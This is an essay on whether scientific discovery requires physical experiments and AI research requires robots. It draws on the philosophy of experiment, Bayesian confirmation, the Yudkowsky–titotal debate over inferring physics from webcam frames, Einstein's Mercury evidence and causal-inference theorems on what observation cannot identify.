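# Does scientific discovery need physical experiments, and does AI-driven research need general-purpose robots?

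## What counts as an experiment, and three meanings of "necessary"

Some people think a good enough reasoner, human or machine, could work out how the world behaves from existing observations, by thought and calculation alone. Others think any reasoner must at some point test its ideas physically, with instruments that detect what human senses can't, so AI systems that do research will need laboratories and perhaps robots to work in them. The two sides often misunderstand each other because "experiment" and "need" each have several meanings.

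### Observing and intervening

A physical experiment deliberately changes a material system and measures the result, whereas observation records what happens without changing it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory and Observation in Science* (2009), someone who notes the colour and shape of a berry on the vine is observing it, while someone who extracts its juice and adds reagents to test for copper compounds is performing an experiment. Boge (2024), in *Re-Assessing the Experiment / Observation-Divide*, similarly distinguishes experimenters, who control the thing they study while taking data, from observers in the field, who take data without interfering.

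Observers and experimenters both use instruments, which are devices that register or amplify signals that human senses miss or measure too coarsely. Using one therefore doesn't make a study an experiment. Boge mentions biologists who compared the calls of rhinoceroses with the testosterone in the males' dung. They used advanced technology and statistics, but they were still observing, because they took care not to disturb the animals.

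Observing a variable and changing it can support different predictions. The standard illustration, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*, is a barometer. Low air pressure causes both a low reading and a storm, so someone who sees the needle fall should expect a storm. Pushing the needle down with a finger gives no reason to expect one, because the air pressure no longer determines the reading. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes such a change as "do". In his notation, P(storm | reading = low) is higher than P(storm), while P(storm | do(reading = low)) equals P(storm). An intervention means setting a variable oneself, so that its usual causes no longer determine it.

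Not every manipulation qualifies. If an experimenter sets a barometer's needle to match the air pressure, the needle's position and storms will still go together. If a doctor hands out a useless pill, patients may improve because they expect to. The philosophers James Woodward and Christopher Hitchcock therefore set four conditions for an intervention. It alone must determine the value of the variable being manipulated. It must affect the outcome only through that variable. It must not be caused by anything that affects the outcome by another route. It must also leave the outcome's other causes unchanged.

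In a natural experiment, circumstances set the variable and the researcher observes the result instead of intervening. For example, a government that picks conscripts by lottery assigns military service nearly at random, so an economist can later compare the two groups as if she had run the lottery herself. Such an event could count as an intervention under Woodward's definition, which doesn't mention human beings. Boge classifies it as observation because no investigator acted. Boge's classification is more useful for deciding whether science needs physical manipulation, since a researcher can use a natural experiment from a desk.

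A simulation calculates what a system would do from a model of it, without touching the system. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013) recounts a decades-long argument among philosophers about whether simulations are experiments. Experiments can also use stand-ins. A chemist manipulates the chemicals themselves, but ecologists who study lab-raised animals in a bottle need an argument that the result carries over to a real lake, just as simulators need one for their models. The bottle experiment can still reveal a cause that nobody thought of, because the bottle may contain it, whereas no run of a simulation will reveal a cause that the programmers left out of the model.

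### Four hard cases

A telescope survey is observation, because astronomers can't prepare a black hole and see what it does next. Other cases are less clear. One team placed detectors around the Great Pyramid of Giza and recorded the cosmic rays passing through it to map the interior. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as hard to classify, since the method comes from experimental particle physics. If the test is whether anyone changed the pyramid, it's observation.

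A randomised drug trial is a good physical experiment. Researchers assign the drug at random, so patients' health and habits don't affect who gets it, and they give the other patients a placebo to control for the effect of expectation. But as Boge points out, researchers also exclude many patients to keep the comparison clean, so the result may not hold for the kinds of people they excluded.

A neural-network training run is harder to classify. Engineers set some quantity (say, how strongly each example changes the network), train the network, and measure its errors. Herbert Simon noted in 1969 that a researcher can run a simulation to learn about the simulation itself. The training run is likewise a real experiment about neural networks, because it is an intervention followed by a measurement, and the network is the thing under study rather than a stand-in for something else. But if the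 network learns from protein data, the run is not an experiment on proteins, only a calculation from existing records about them. Because neural-network researchers can experiment without a wet lab (a laboratory that handles liquids, chemicals or living material), their field is a poor guide to how research in biology would go.

Usage in the AI literature blurs the distinction between physical and computational experiments. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, defines an "AI Scientist" as a system that, among other things, carries out experiments physically or computationally, so a program that runs only computational experiments can meet the definition.

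A computer search for a proof is neither observation nor experiment. As King says, mathematicians establish claims by proof and not by physical test. The philosophers John Symons and Ramón Alvarado argue that the certainty of mathematics isn't enough to justify trust in a computing device, which also requires evidence that the device works. But that evidence is about the machine, and the mathematics itself still requires no physical measurement.

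### Proposing a hypothesis and confirming it

The word "discovery" can mean having an idea or confirming it, and the two can happen decades apart. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Discovery* traces the distinction to William Whewell, who in 1840 separated having a "happy thought" from developing it and from verifying it. Twentieth-century philosophers spoke of the context of discovery and the context of justification. Physicists proposed the Higgs boson in 1964 but had no confirmation until they detected it in 2012.

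Proposing a hypothesis often requires no new experiment. In 1986 Don Swanson connected papers on fish oil and blood viscosity with papers on Raynaud's syndrome, a circulation disorder, to reach a hypothesis that no publication had stated. King cites this as a founding case of generating hypotheses from the literature. But experiments can also supply ideas as well as test them. Michael Faraday discovered electromagnetic induction at the bench, before Maxwell's equations existed and could be used to deduce it.

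For confirming there is some simple arithmetic. Bayes' rule takes the probability that someone gives a hypothesis before seeing the evidence (the prior) and turns it into the probability they should give it afterwards (the posterior):

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / [P(E | H) × P(H) + P(E | not H) × P(not H)]

H is the hypothesis, E is the evidence, and P(E | H) is the probability of getting that evidence if the hypothesis is true. Suppose a doctor thinks there is a 20% chance that a new drug works. A trial has an 80% chance of showing a clear benefit if the drug works, and a 5% chance of showing one by luck if it doesn't. If the trial shows a benefit, the posterior probability that the drug works is 0.8 × 0.2 divided by (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.8), or 0.16 / 0.20, which is 80%.

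Now suppose the doctor has only hospital records, which show that patients who took the drug recovered more often. Healthier patients tend to ask for new drugs, so there was a 60% chance of seeing this pattern even if the drug is useless. If the drug works, the chance is 80%, as before. The posterior is 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.48), or 25%, only slightly above the prior of 20%. Records from ten more hospitals with the same sort of patients wouldn't help much, because they would have the same bias.

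*Philosophy of Autonomous Science* (Krenn and Champion, 2026) describes Bayesian surprise, a standard measure of how far evidence shifts a belief. It is zero when the evidence leaves the belief unchanged. In the example, it is 1.2 bits for the trial and about 0.01 bits for the records.

The rule doesn't favour experiments as such. If the hospitals had run short of the drug and drawn lots for it, their records might have been as good as a trial. But the philosopher Samir Okasha has used Bayesian reasoning to argue that experiments are better at confirming laws, and Boge restates the argument. Take a law of the form "all F are G". Finding by chance a thing that is both F and G may teach us nothing, because the law may not make such a find more likely. But if an experimenter makes a thing F and then checks whether it is G, the result could refute the law. If the outcome wasn't already certain,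 finding that the thing is G must raise the law's probability.

Boge thinks this is right in some cases but that observation works better in others. His best example is the series of studies at Western Electric's Hawthorne plant, published in 1939. Researchers dimmed the lights step by step to see how productivity would suffer, and it didn't start to fall until the room was about as bright as moonlight. According to a later analysis, the researchers' attention had motivated the workers enough to make up for the dim light. Running the experiment had therefore distorted the result, and a hidden observer might have done better.

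### Three meanings of "necessary"

"Science needs experiments" can mean at least three things:

1. **Necessity in principle.** Without experiments there are truths that nobody could ever learn, however much they observed and however well they reasoned.
2. **Necessity now.** Existing records don't settle the questions that scientists want to answer, so somebody has to run new experiments.
3. **A limit on speed.** Experiments take longer than the thinking does, so they set the pace of research.

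Duraisamy (2025), in *Active Inference AI Systems for Scientific Discovery*, comes close to asserting necessity in principle. He argues that science depends on knowing what happens when somebody deliberately perturbs a system, and that this knowledge "cannot be passively observed in static data". He then concedes that an AI might acquire it from "a reliable causal model" of the world instead. An AI with such a model would need no laboratory, but if none exists, somebody has to build the model, presumably with the help of experiments. The argument therefore establishes at most that someone must have intervened at some time, not that the next discovery requires a new intervention.

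Duraisamy also appeals to Gödel's incompleteness theorems, by which any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some truths unproved, and to Stephen Wolfram's computational irreducibility, the idea that many processes can only be predicted by running them step by step. Neither seems to show that experiments are necessary. A physicist who cannot prove a law from axioms may still be able to infer it from observations, and a computer with the right rule could work through an irreducible process, though slowly. A simpler and stronger argument is that logic permits many different worlds, and we cannot tell by thought alone which one is ours. But this shows only that we need data, which observations can provide. The case for experiments also requires that some questions are not identifiable from observation, meaning that even unlimited observations would not settle them under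 the assumptions we are willing to make. There are proofs of this for certain causal questions.

One can consistently accept one of the three claims and deny another. John von Neumann, an early advocate of computers in physics, complained that physicists were conducting many difficult experiments to find facts they should have been able to derive from theory. He accepted that experiments were necessary to find those facts at the time, but only because physicists lacked the calculating power to derive them, so he denied that the experiments were necessary in principle.

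The opposite combination also makes sense. Someone may think that certain truths can't be discovered without intervention, but that the published results of centuries of experiments might already be enough to answer a given question. A reasoner who works from those results is still relying on other people's experiments. The claim that a superintelligence could infer much of physics from a few frames of a falling apple is far bolder, because it implies that the superintelligence would need neither new experiments nor most of the published results.

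What limits the speed of research varies by field. Duraisamy notes that a single protein crystallography experiment, which finds the shape of a protein molecule, might take months and cost thousands of dollars. In high-energy physics, he says, the bottleneck has shifted to managing complexity. Particle physicists still need their collider, but it may not be what slows them down.

Research on coffee shows how all three claims can bear on one question. Observational studies suggest that coffee drinkers have a lower risk of type 2 diabetes, while experiments find that caffeine raises blood pressure and blood glucose. The trials so far have lasted weeks or months, and a review that Boge quotes calls for long-term randomised trials. Such a trial may not be necessary in principle, because a lucky natural experiment could settle the question, but it does look necessary now. A trial of lifelong coffee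 drinking would also take a lifetime, no matter how capable the person or machine that designed it.

### Who does the manual work

Even if new experiments are necessary, it doesn't follow that robots have to perform them. Someone or something has to pour the liquids and align the lenses, but the person or system that chose the experiment doesn't have to do this work. Krenn's programs have designed set-ups for producing entangled photons that no physicist had found, and laboratories have since carried out many experiments designed this way.

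A human technician, laboratory automation or a general-purpose robot could do the job. Laboratory automation means machines that carry out the steps they were built or programmed to perform. King dates the first direct control of laboratory equipment by an AI system to 1990. When the software also uses each result to choose the next experiment, the arrangement is called a self-driving laboratory. A general-purpose robot would be able to take on new manual tasks, using tools and rooms made for people, without anyone re-engineering it for each task.

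So the case for robots needs its own premises. It depends on how much laboratory work fixed machines can't do, and whether there are enough people to do that work fast enough to keep up with the software. Someone convinced that science will always need experiments can still expect technicians and fixed machines to do all of them. Even if calculation could in principle replace most experiments, people may still want robots, because for many questions the experiment would be cheaper.

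## How much physics could be inferred from a few images

In *That Alien Message* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, claimed that a superintelligence connected to a webcam would have thought of general relativity by the third frame of a falling apple. It might even guess the theory from a single frame showing a bent blade of grass. General relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915, describes gravity as a curvature of space and time, while Newton described it as a force between masses. The two theories make almost exactly the same predictions in everyday conditions, so his example is an extreme case of inferring a lot from very little.

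### Yudkowsky's argument

The argument has four steps:

1. The laws of physics are short to write down, and mathematicians can invent the mathematics they use without looking at the world. Bernhard Riemann worked out the geometry of curved spaces decades before Einstein had a use for it.
2. People use only a tiny part of the information in what they see. Yudkowsky thinks this was true even of Einstein.
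3. There is a limit on how much anyone can learn from data, but it's a generous one. On average, one more bit (the answer to a single yes-or-no question) can rule out at most half of the remaining probability.
4. So a superintelligence that used its data far better than people do would be considering general relativity after three frames.

Yudkowsky illustrates this with a story. On an Earth where the average IQ is 140 by our scale, stars start changing brightness, one each second, and after about a month and a half the changes form a grid of 4,194,304 bits. The next grid comes ten years later. Scientists work out that the grids are pictures of objects in a five-dimensional space, and then work out how the objects move. The humans in the story stand for an AI, and the slow and rather dim aliens who send the grids stand for us.

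The claim in the story is more cautious than the one in the sentence about the apple. Two theories survive the first grid, until the second rules one out. The third grid forces a major revision of the laws of motion. To avoid fooling themselves, the scientists show new students the first 32 rows of a grid and check how well the students' theories predict the other 224. The humans also read some of the aliens' physics papers before taking over the aliens' world. As one reader commented on the essay, the humans had thousands of years of their own science to draw on from the start.

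The arithmetic in the third step is sound. Twenty bits could single out one hypothesis among a million equally likely ones, since 2²⁰ is about a million. A theory might take a few thousand bits to write down, and even a small uncompressed webcam frame (640 by 480 pixels, with 24 bits of colour each) has over seven million, which is more than enough. But a bit rules out half the probability only if the remaining hypotheses are evenly split over what it will be, and it rules out nothing if they all predict the same value.

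### Solomonoff induction

In the 1960s the mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed an ideal way of learning from data, now called Solomonoff induction. Yudkowsky uses it as his measure of how much one could learn from the data.

The hypotheses are all the computer programs that could have produced the data. Before any data arrive, a program n bits long gets a weight of 2^−n, so a program ten bits longer than another starts with about a thousandth of its weight. As data arrive, the method discards every program whose output doesn't match. The programs that remain then vote on the next bit, each according to its weight. In symbols, the probability of seeing a string of data x is:

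M(x) = the sum of 2^−length(p), over all programs p whose output begins with x

If the world runs on a short program, this method learns fast. Suppose a program of K bits produces the data. The method never discards that program, so the probability it gives to the true data never falls below 2^−K. We can measure its error by counting 1 bit whenever it gave the actual outcome a probability of one half, 2 bits for a quarter, and so on. The total error never exceeds K bits, however long the data go on.

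The same result shows that no computer can carry out the method. If one could, a short program could run the predictor and, at each step, output whichever bit the predictor considered less likely. The predictor's loss would be at least 1 bit at every step, so its total loss would grow without limit. This contradicts the result, which puts a fixed limit on the total loss for any sequence that a short program produces. The practical difficulty is that some programs run forever without producing anything, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can identify them all.

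Real machines can only approximate Solomonoff induction, for example by trying short programs for a limited time. Yudkowsky uses the method only as an upper limit, and says he would bet, though not at extreme odds, that no superintelligence will come close to it. The weights also depend somewhat on the programming language. Changing the language changes the length of the shortest program for any output by no more than a fixed number of bits. This hardly matters after a lot of data, but it might matter a good deal after three frames.

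### What three frames leave open

A computational physicist who writes under the name titotal replied in 2023 that the apple passage is wrong, or at least misleading. He concedes that a superintelligence could easily do the mathematics, and that the first image would rule out a vast number of possible worlds. He also concedes that it could infer from two frames of a slowly turning apple that space has three dimensions, because marks near the middle of the red patch would shift further than marks near the edge, and some marks would disappear on one side as new ones appeared on the other.

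After that, he argues, additional data quickly becomes less informative. Once twenty frames have shown an apple accelerating at a constant rate, the twenty-first adds almost nothing. A 400-megapixel photograph taken with the lens cap on is hardly more informative than one from a toy camera. Yudkowsky agrees that a redundant message conveys no more than its compressed version, but he and titotal disagree about how much information is left after compression.

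Three frames are too few to test whether the acceleration is constant. If the only data are the apple's heights at three equally spaced moments, some constant acceleration will always fit them exactly, so a fourth frame is needed to test it. The reasoner also couldn't work out the acceleration in metres per second squared without already knowing the apple's size and the time between frames.

Many theories would also fit the video. titotal suggests the camera could be in an accelerating spaceship, or the ground could exert a constant force on everything. An unseen property like electric charge could be responsible, or things might simply speed up unless something stops them. Newton's theory looks extravagant by comparison, because it requires an object outside the picture that is about 25 orders of magnitude more massive than anything in it and whose centre is millions of times further away.

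Solomonoff's weights make the objection more exact. Suppose that one program uses a constant downward acceleration and another uses general relativity, that they predict the same pixels, and that the relativistic program is 100 bits longer. The relativistic program starts out about 10³⁰ times less likely, and more frames won't change that ratio, because both programs fit every frame equally well. Its relative probability can rise only if the images show something that it predicts correctly and the simpler program gets wrong.

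The differences are far too small for a webcam to detect. Near the Earth's surface, general relativity corrects Newton's predictions by at most about one part in a billion, which is less than the width of an atom over a ten-centimetre fall. Newton's inverse-square law says that gravity weakens with distance, but even this changes the apple's acceleration by only about three parts in ten million over a one-metre fall.

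### Two apples and a torsion balance

Suppose the video shows two apples falling side by side. They don't move towards each other, so a reasoner who knew nothing of the Earth would take this as evidence against the idea that masses attract. titotal works out how strong the attraction would be for apples of 0.1 kg each, half a metre apart. Newton's law gives:

F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r² = 6.67 × 10⁻¹¹ × 0.1 × 0.1 / 0.5² ≈ 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons

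Dividing the force by the mass of an apple gives an acceleration of about 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹ m/s². Starting from rest, and with no other forces acting, each apple would move about 1.3 nanometres in ten seconds. Titotal's figure for the acceleration is about ten times too low, apparently because he didn't divide by the mass. He therefore calculates that the apples would move only about a tenth of a nanometre in that time, and would take five days to collide rather than about 30 hours.

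His conclusion still holds. If each pixel covers a millimetre, 1.3 nanometres is less than a 700,000th of a pixel. He estimates that a gentle breeze pushes on an apple with a force of 0.02 newtons, roughly seven billion times the gravitational attraction between the two apples. Averaging over a huge number of videos might not help, because two apples side by side could alter the airflow in a way that draws them together slightly every time.

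Henry Cavendish measured the gravitational attraction between ordinary objects in 1798, but he needed an apparatus built for the purpose, and as titotal says, nobody runs an experiment like that by accident. He hung a rod from a thin wire, with a small lead ball at each end, and brought lead balls of about 160 kg close to them. The pull on each small ball was only about a fifty-millionth of its weight, but it turned the rod enough for him to measure. He enclosed the apparatus to keep out draughts and read it from outside through telescopes. He also intervened by moving the heavy balls to the other side, and watched the rod turn the other way.

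He then concludes that an AI could not work out the laws of physics "without the actual experiments". This goes too far for gravity. Newton found the inverse-square law largely from the motions of the planets and the Moon, which nobody can manipulate. Planets move through nearly empty space around one dominant mass, so there is no breeze to correct for. The apple video fails because it's on the wrong scale, and observations on the right scale can reveal a lot without any experiment. But Newton couldn't learn from astronomy how strongly two lead balls attract each other, because that required an experiment like Cavendish's.

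### Thinking of a theory and having grounds to believe it

The two sides also disagree about what the passage claims. Yudkowsky says general relativity would be "a hypothesis under direct consideration", perhaps ranked below Newtonian mechanics, but he doesn't say the superintelligence would believe it. titotal takes him to mean that Newton's law would come near the top of the list and general relativity would get a decently high probability. titotal admits other readings are possible, but says merely writing down the equations would prove little, since a monkey at a typewriter could do that.

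Solomonoff induction assigns some probability to every computable theory before the first frame arrives. If "consideration" only means having some probability, the frames of the apple make no difference. For the third frame to matter, the frames must make general relativity probable enough that a machine with finite computing power would spend time on it. This is a stronger claim than that the superintelligence would assign the theory some probability, but it doesn't imply that the superintelligence would have grounds to believe it.

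This intermediate claim is easier to defend than the one titotal attacks. His accelerating spaceship is close to the idea that led Einstein to general relativity, which is that someone in a small closed room can't tell gravity from acceleration. A reasoner who knew the geometry of curved spaces might well think of using it to explain why an apple falls. But the main reason to take that explanation seriously is that everything falls the same way whatever it's made of, and a video of one apple can't show that.

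A better defence is that the shortest program that produces the picture of the apple might include the laws of physics. An apple is complicated, so a program that describes its picture pixel by pixel would be long. A program that states the laws of physics, simulates the whole universe from the beginning and then specifies where and when to find the apple might be shorter, since it takes fewer than 400 bits to specify a place and time in the observable universe to the nearest millimetre and millisecond. If that program is the shortest, the real laws of physics are part of the best explanation of the picture, because they produce apples and people with webcams. Yudkowsky has something like this in mind when he imagines simulating every universe with simple physics and looking for those that contain an Earth.

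This argument may be right about the theoretical limit, but it's little use to a real machine, which couldn't simulate even one universe in that detail, let alone all of them. It also isn't clear that 400 bits would be enough. If chance played a part in producing this particular apple, the program would also have to specify how those chance events turned out. And the argument works better for chemistry and quantum mechanics than for general relativity, since apples might grow just as well in a universe with Newtonian gravity.

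A defender could reply that a reasoner who understood light would already doubt Newtonian gravity, because Newton's force acts instantly at any distance and relativity doesn't allow that. Einstein reasoned this way, but he had Maxwell's equations, whereas a webcam reduces the light at each point to three numbers, for red, green and blue, and loses most of the information in the spectrum.

The two sample pictures that titotal gives his readers are computer graphics, made with code that included neither Newton's gravity nor Einstein's. He reveals this only after asking how a superintelligence might deduce general relativity from the pictures. A reasoner who reached that theory from them would be right about our universe, but nothing about how the apple fell or the grass bent would have supported the conclusion.

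A contest on the forum LessWrong shows what people can infer from raw data alone when the conditions are good. *Contest: An Alien Message* (2022) gave readers two weeks to decode a binary file, and according to *Alien Message Contest Solution*, they did it in two days. One reader's program, less than twenty lines long, reproduced the file exactly by generating all 2,095 numbers from three starting values and a simple rule for adding more. But the file contained no noise, and the solvers recognised its standard format for storing numbers. Every number in the file also depended on the rule, whereas general relativity has no comparable effect on a video of an apple.

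### Mercury's orbit and the 1919 eclipse

Einstein's work is a more realistic test of how far a reasoner can get with existing data. *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses it this way and also lists ways to replace slow tests with thought. According to the page, eight years passed before astronomers tested general relativity on new data, at the solar eclipse of 1919, but the wait didn't hold science back because the theory was already "clearly correct". It explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory could not.

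Mercury's orbit is an ellipse, and its closest point to the Sun, the perihelion, slowly moves around the Sun. Measured from Earth, it moves about 5,600 arcseconds per century (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). The slow wobble of the Earth's axis and the pull of the other planets account for all but about 43 arcseconds of this. titotal gives 38, Urbain Le Verrier's original figure from 1859, which Simon Newcomb later revised to 43.

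General relativity predicts an extra rotation in each orbit of:

6πGM / [c² × a × (1 − e²)]

Here M is the mass of the Sun, c is the speed of light, a is half the length of the ellipse, and e measures how stretched the ellipse is. For Mercury this comes to about 0.1035 arcseconds per orbit. Mercury goes round the Sun 415 times in a century, so the total is about 43 arcseconds per century.

Einstein had no spare constant that he could adjust to get this number, but others did. In 1894 the astronomer Asaph Hall pointed out that Mercury's orbit would make sense if gravity weakened with distance to the power of 2.00000016 instead of exactly 2. He had to choose that exponent to fit the data, so by Bayes' rule the fit supports his law much less than it supports Einstein's theory. It doesn't matter under Bayes' rule whether the data came before the theory, as long as nobody tuned the theory to match.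 So *If Anyone Builds It* is right that general relativity had strong support before the eclipse, and probably also right that scientists insist on new predictions partly because they don't trust each other, or themselves, not to tune.

"Clearly correct" is still too strong. Einstein finished general relativity less than four years before the eclipse. The eight-year figure counts from 1911, when he had a more primitive theory that predicted only about half as much bending of starlight. In 1913 he and his friend Michele Besso used another draft of the theory to calculate the extra rotation of Mercury's orbit, and got 18 arcseconds. Einstein later gave this result as one of his reasons for abandoning the draft. The Mercury data therefore helped even Einstein tell an attractive wrong theory from the right one.

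The eclipse also tested the effect of gravity on light. General relativity predicts that starlight grazing the Sun will bend by 1.75 arcseconds, twice what Newton's theory predicts if light consists of particles that fall like anything else. Astronomers measured 1.98 arcseconds in Brazil, with an error of about 0.12, and 1.61 on the island of Príncipe, with an error of about 0.3. These results favoured Einstein, but *If Anyone Builds It* somewhat overstates the agreement by calling it precise.

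The Mercury record rested on many measurements. Le Verrier used the times at which observers with telescopes and clocks had seen Mercury cross the face of the Sun between 1697 and 1848. He also needed the masses and orbits of the other planets to calculate how much of Mercury's motion Newton's theory could explain. All of this came from observation, but Einstein's theory also drew on experiments. He came to it through Maxwell's equations, which summed up decades of laboratory work on electricity and magnetism. He also relied on the fact that different materials fall at the same rate, which Loránd Eötvös had tested with a torsion balance much like Cavendish's.

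Einstein didn't have to run new experiments because other people had already taken the measurements he needed. An AI that had read everything published before 1915 would be in much the same position. Researchers have begun training models on old texts to test questions like this.

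## What intervention can settle that observation cannot

Newton could infer a law of gravity from the motions of the planets because almost nothing but gravity affects how they move. In a cell or a hospital, many causes act at once and some go unrecorded, so even unlimited observations may not show which variables affect which. Settling that requires an intervention or knowledge from another source.

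### Two models of the same data

Suppose researchers have measured the levels of two proteins, X and Y, in a huge number of people. They have rescaled the numbers so that each protein has an average of 0 and a variance of 1 (the variance is the average squared distance from the mean). The correlation between the two is 0.8. Two simple models would explain this:

- In model A, X varies by itself with variance 1, and Y = 0.8X + noise. The noise has variance 0.36 and doesn't depend on X.
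- In model B, Y varies by itself with variance 1, and X = 0.8Y + noise. The noise again has variance 0.36 and doesn't depend on Y.

In both models, X and Y follow the bell-shaped Gaussian distribution. Under model A, the variance of Y is 0.8² × 1 + 0.36 = 1, and the correlation between X and Y is 0.8. Model B gives the same values with X and Y swapped. A Gaussian distribution has no other features that could differ, so both models give every possible set of observations the same probability. By Bayes' rule, someone who starts out thinking the models equally likely will still think so however many observations they make.

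Researchers can distinguish the two models by setting everyone's X to 2. The average of Y would then become 1.6 under model A but stay at 0 under model B, because the experiment overrides the equation for X and does nothing to Y. Looking up people who already have an X of 2 wouldn't help, since their average Y is 1.6 under both models.

A third possibility is that something unmeasured raises both X and Y, and neither affects the other, so setting one wouldn't change the other. Hidden causes can also be present when X does affect Y. For any number b, a model in which Y = bX + noise can produce the observed correlation of 0.8 if hidden causes make the noise correlate with X by the right amount. If b is −1, raising someone's X by 2 lowers their Y by 2, even though people with more X usually have more Y. So unless the researchers can assume something about hidden causes, they can't determine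 the size of the effect, or even its direction, from their data.

### Structural causal models

Researchers use structural causal models to prove general results about what intervention can settle that observation cannot. *The Causal-Neural Connection* (Xia, Lee and colleagues, 2021) defines a structural causal model as having four parts: the variables under study, background variables that the model doesn't explain, an equation for each studied variable, and probabilities for the background variables. Each equation computes its variable from other studied variables and the background variables. An intervention replaces one variable's equation with a constant and leaves the other equations unchanged.

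*Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (Pearl, 2018) sorts the questions that such a model can answer into three levels: seeing, doing and imagining. Reading a barometer is an example of seeing, and pushing its needle is an example of doing. Imagining covers counterfactuals, such as whether a patient who took a drug and died would have lived without it.

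Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2021), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, give a medical example in which the survival rate observed among patients who take a drug differs from the rate if every patient were given it. A quarter of patients are naturally resistant to a disease, but nobody records which ones. Nearly all the resistant patients have high blood pressure and none of the others do. Doctors give the drug to 90% of the patients with high blood pressure and 10% of the rest. Every resistant patient who takes the drug survives, and every other patient who takes it dies. Without the drug, 70% of resistant patients and 30% of the others survive.

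If everyone were given the drug, 25% would survive, compared with 40% if nobody were. Yet in the hospital's records, 74% of the patients who took the drug survived, compared with 32% of those who didn't. The records are misleading because about three-quarters of the patients who took the drug were resistant.

The hospital could have the same records even if the drug did nothing, because the hidden factors that determine who gets the drug might also determine who survives, independently of the drug. Bareinboim and colleagues describe such a model, in which about 44% of patients survive whether or not they get the drug.

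A lack of correlation isn't conclusive either. In another of their examples, half of the patients who take a treatment recover, and so do half of those who don't. The treatment may be useless, or it could be that a quarter of all patients would recover only with the treatment and none of them take it. In that second case, treating everyone would raise the recovery rate from 50% to 75%.

### The Causal Hierarchy Theorem

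These examples illustrate a general result called the Causal Hierarchy Theorem. For almost all structural causal models, observations aren't enough to determine the effects of every intervention, and even knowing all those effects isn't enough to determine every counterfactual. "Almost all" means that a model picked at random, using any smooth distribution over the possible models, has zero probability of being an exception.

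Only the claim about counterfactuals needs this qualifier. Observations alone never determine the effects of every intervention, because one can always construct a second model that matches all the observations but predicts a different result for some intervention. If the original model's variables are correlated, one way to do this is to remove every causal link between them and let a single hidden cause drive them all. Experiments do sometimes determine every counterfactual, for example when Y simply copies X.

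The theorem rules out learning every effect from observations without assumptions, but it doesn't rule out learning some effects from observation. Bareinboim and colleagues say it shouldn't be taken as a general impossibility result, since much of their field consists of finding modest assumptions that make particular effects identifiable. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, likewise describe causal inference as requiring assumptions beyond those needed to study associations.

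More computing power doesn't solve this problem. Xia and colleagues proved that for any structural causal model there is a set of neural networks that reproduces it exactly, including its interventions and counterfactuals. But training on observations alone won't reliably find those networks, because other networks fit the observations equally well and predict different effects of interventions. A superintelligence with only the observations could list every model that fits them, but it would have no grounds in the data for choosing among them.

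Experiments have a similar limit. Say a randomised trial finds that half the patients recover with a drug and half without it. The drug might do nothing, or it might cure half the patients and kill the other half, who would have recovered without it. The trial can't distinguish these possibilities, because nobody can both give a patient the drug and withhold it. Further experiments might, if they found a gene that marks the patients who benefit. But Ibeling and Icard (2021), in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, proved that nobody could statistically confirm any assumption strong enough to settle all such counterfactuals, even with unlimited data from every possible experiment on the variables in question. For most of science this matters less than it might seem, because a chemist usually wants to know what a compound does, not what would have happened in a particular flask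 under other conditions.

### Which diagrams observation can rule out

Observation can still rule out many causal models. Researchers draw these models as diagrams, with an arrow from each cause to its effects. Two diagrams are Markov equivalent if they imply the same independences among the variables, including those that appear only among cases where certain other variables have the same values.

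Fire causes smoke, and smoke sets off an alarm. Fires and alarms therefore go together, but once we know how much smoke there is, the alarm gives no further information about whether there is a fire. The same pattern would follow if alarms caused smoke and smoke caused fire, or if smoke caused both fires and alarms, so the causal diagrams for these three cases are Markov equivalent.

The pattern is different when two causes share an effect. A flat battery and an empty tank can each stop a car from starting, and in cars generally the two are unrelated. Among cars that won't start, though, finding petrol in the tank makes a flat battery more likely. If there are no hidden causes, no other diagram of the three variables implies this pattern, so someone could work out the direction of both arrows just by keeping records. They would also have to assume that no two influences cancel out exactly,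 making related variables look independent. This assumption is called faithfulness.

With three variables, there are 25 possible diagrams without loops, and they fall into 11 classes of equivalent diagrams. Six of the 25 link every pair of variables, and all six belong to the same class. So the hardest systems to work out by observation are those in which every variable is linked to every other.

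### How many experiments it takes

Experiments can distinguish between causal diagrams that observation can't. *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary* (Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines, 2012) gives the number of experiments needed to find every causal link among N variables. If each experiment randomises one variable, N − 1 experiments are always enough and, in the worst case, necessary. If each experiment can randomise any number of variables independently, about log₂(N) + 1 are enough.

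The second figure holds because each experiment can test many pairs of variables at once. When researchers randomise X and leave Y alone, they learn whether X affects Y. If it doesn't, they still need to know whether Y affects X or the two are unconnected. They can find out by randomising Y and not X, or by leaving both alone and checking whether they are associated. They learn nothing about the link between X and Y if they randomise both at once.

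For 1,000 variables, one can number them from 0 to 999 and write each number with ten binary digits. In the first experiment, the researchers randomise every variable whose first digit is 1, in the second every variable whose second digit is 1, and so on. Any two numbers differ in at least one digit, so in at least one experiment the researchers randomise one of the pair and not the other. Every pair also gets a second useful test, because no number up to 999 consists of ten ones, so the researchers never randomise any variable every time. Ten experiments therefore do the work of 999. (The simple formula gives about 11, but the extra one is needed only when N is an exact power of two.)

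This saving requires randomising around 500 variables independently in one experiment, which is often infeasible. If each experiment can randomise at most four variables, the method that Eberhardt and colleagues describe takes 499 experiments.

Their results also depend on several assumptions:

- There are no hidden variables that affect two or more of the measured ones.
- There is no selection bias, which occurs when the way cases enter the data depends on the variables. Two unrelated illnesses can look related in hospital records because either one puts people in hospital.
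- There is no feedback, so no variable affects itself through a chain of others.
- The researchers have enough data to tell exactly which variables are independent, and the system satisfies faithfulness.

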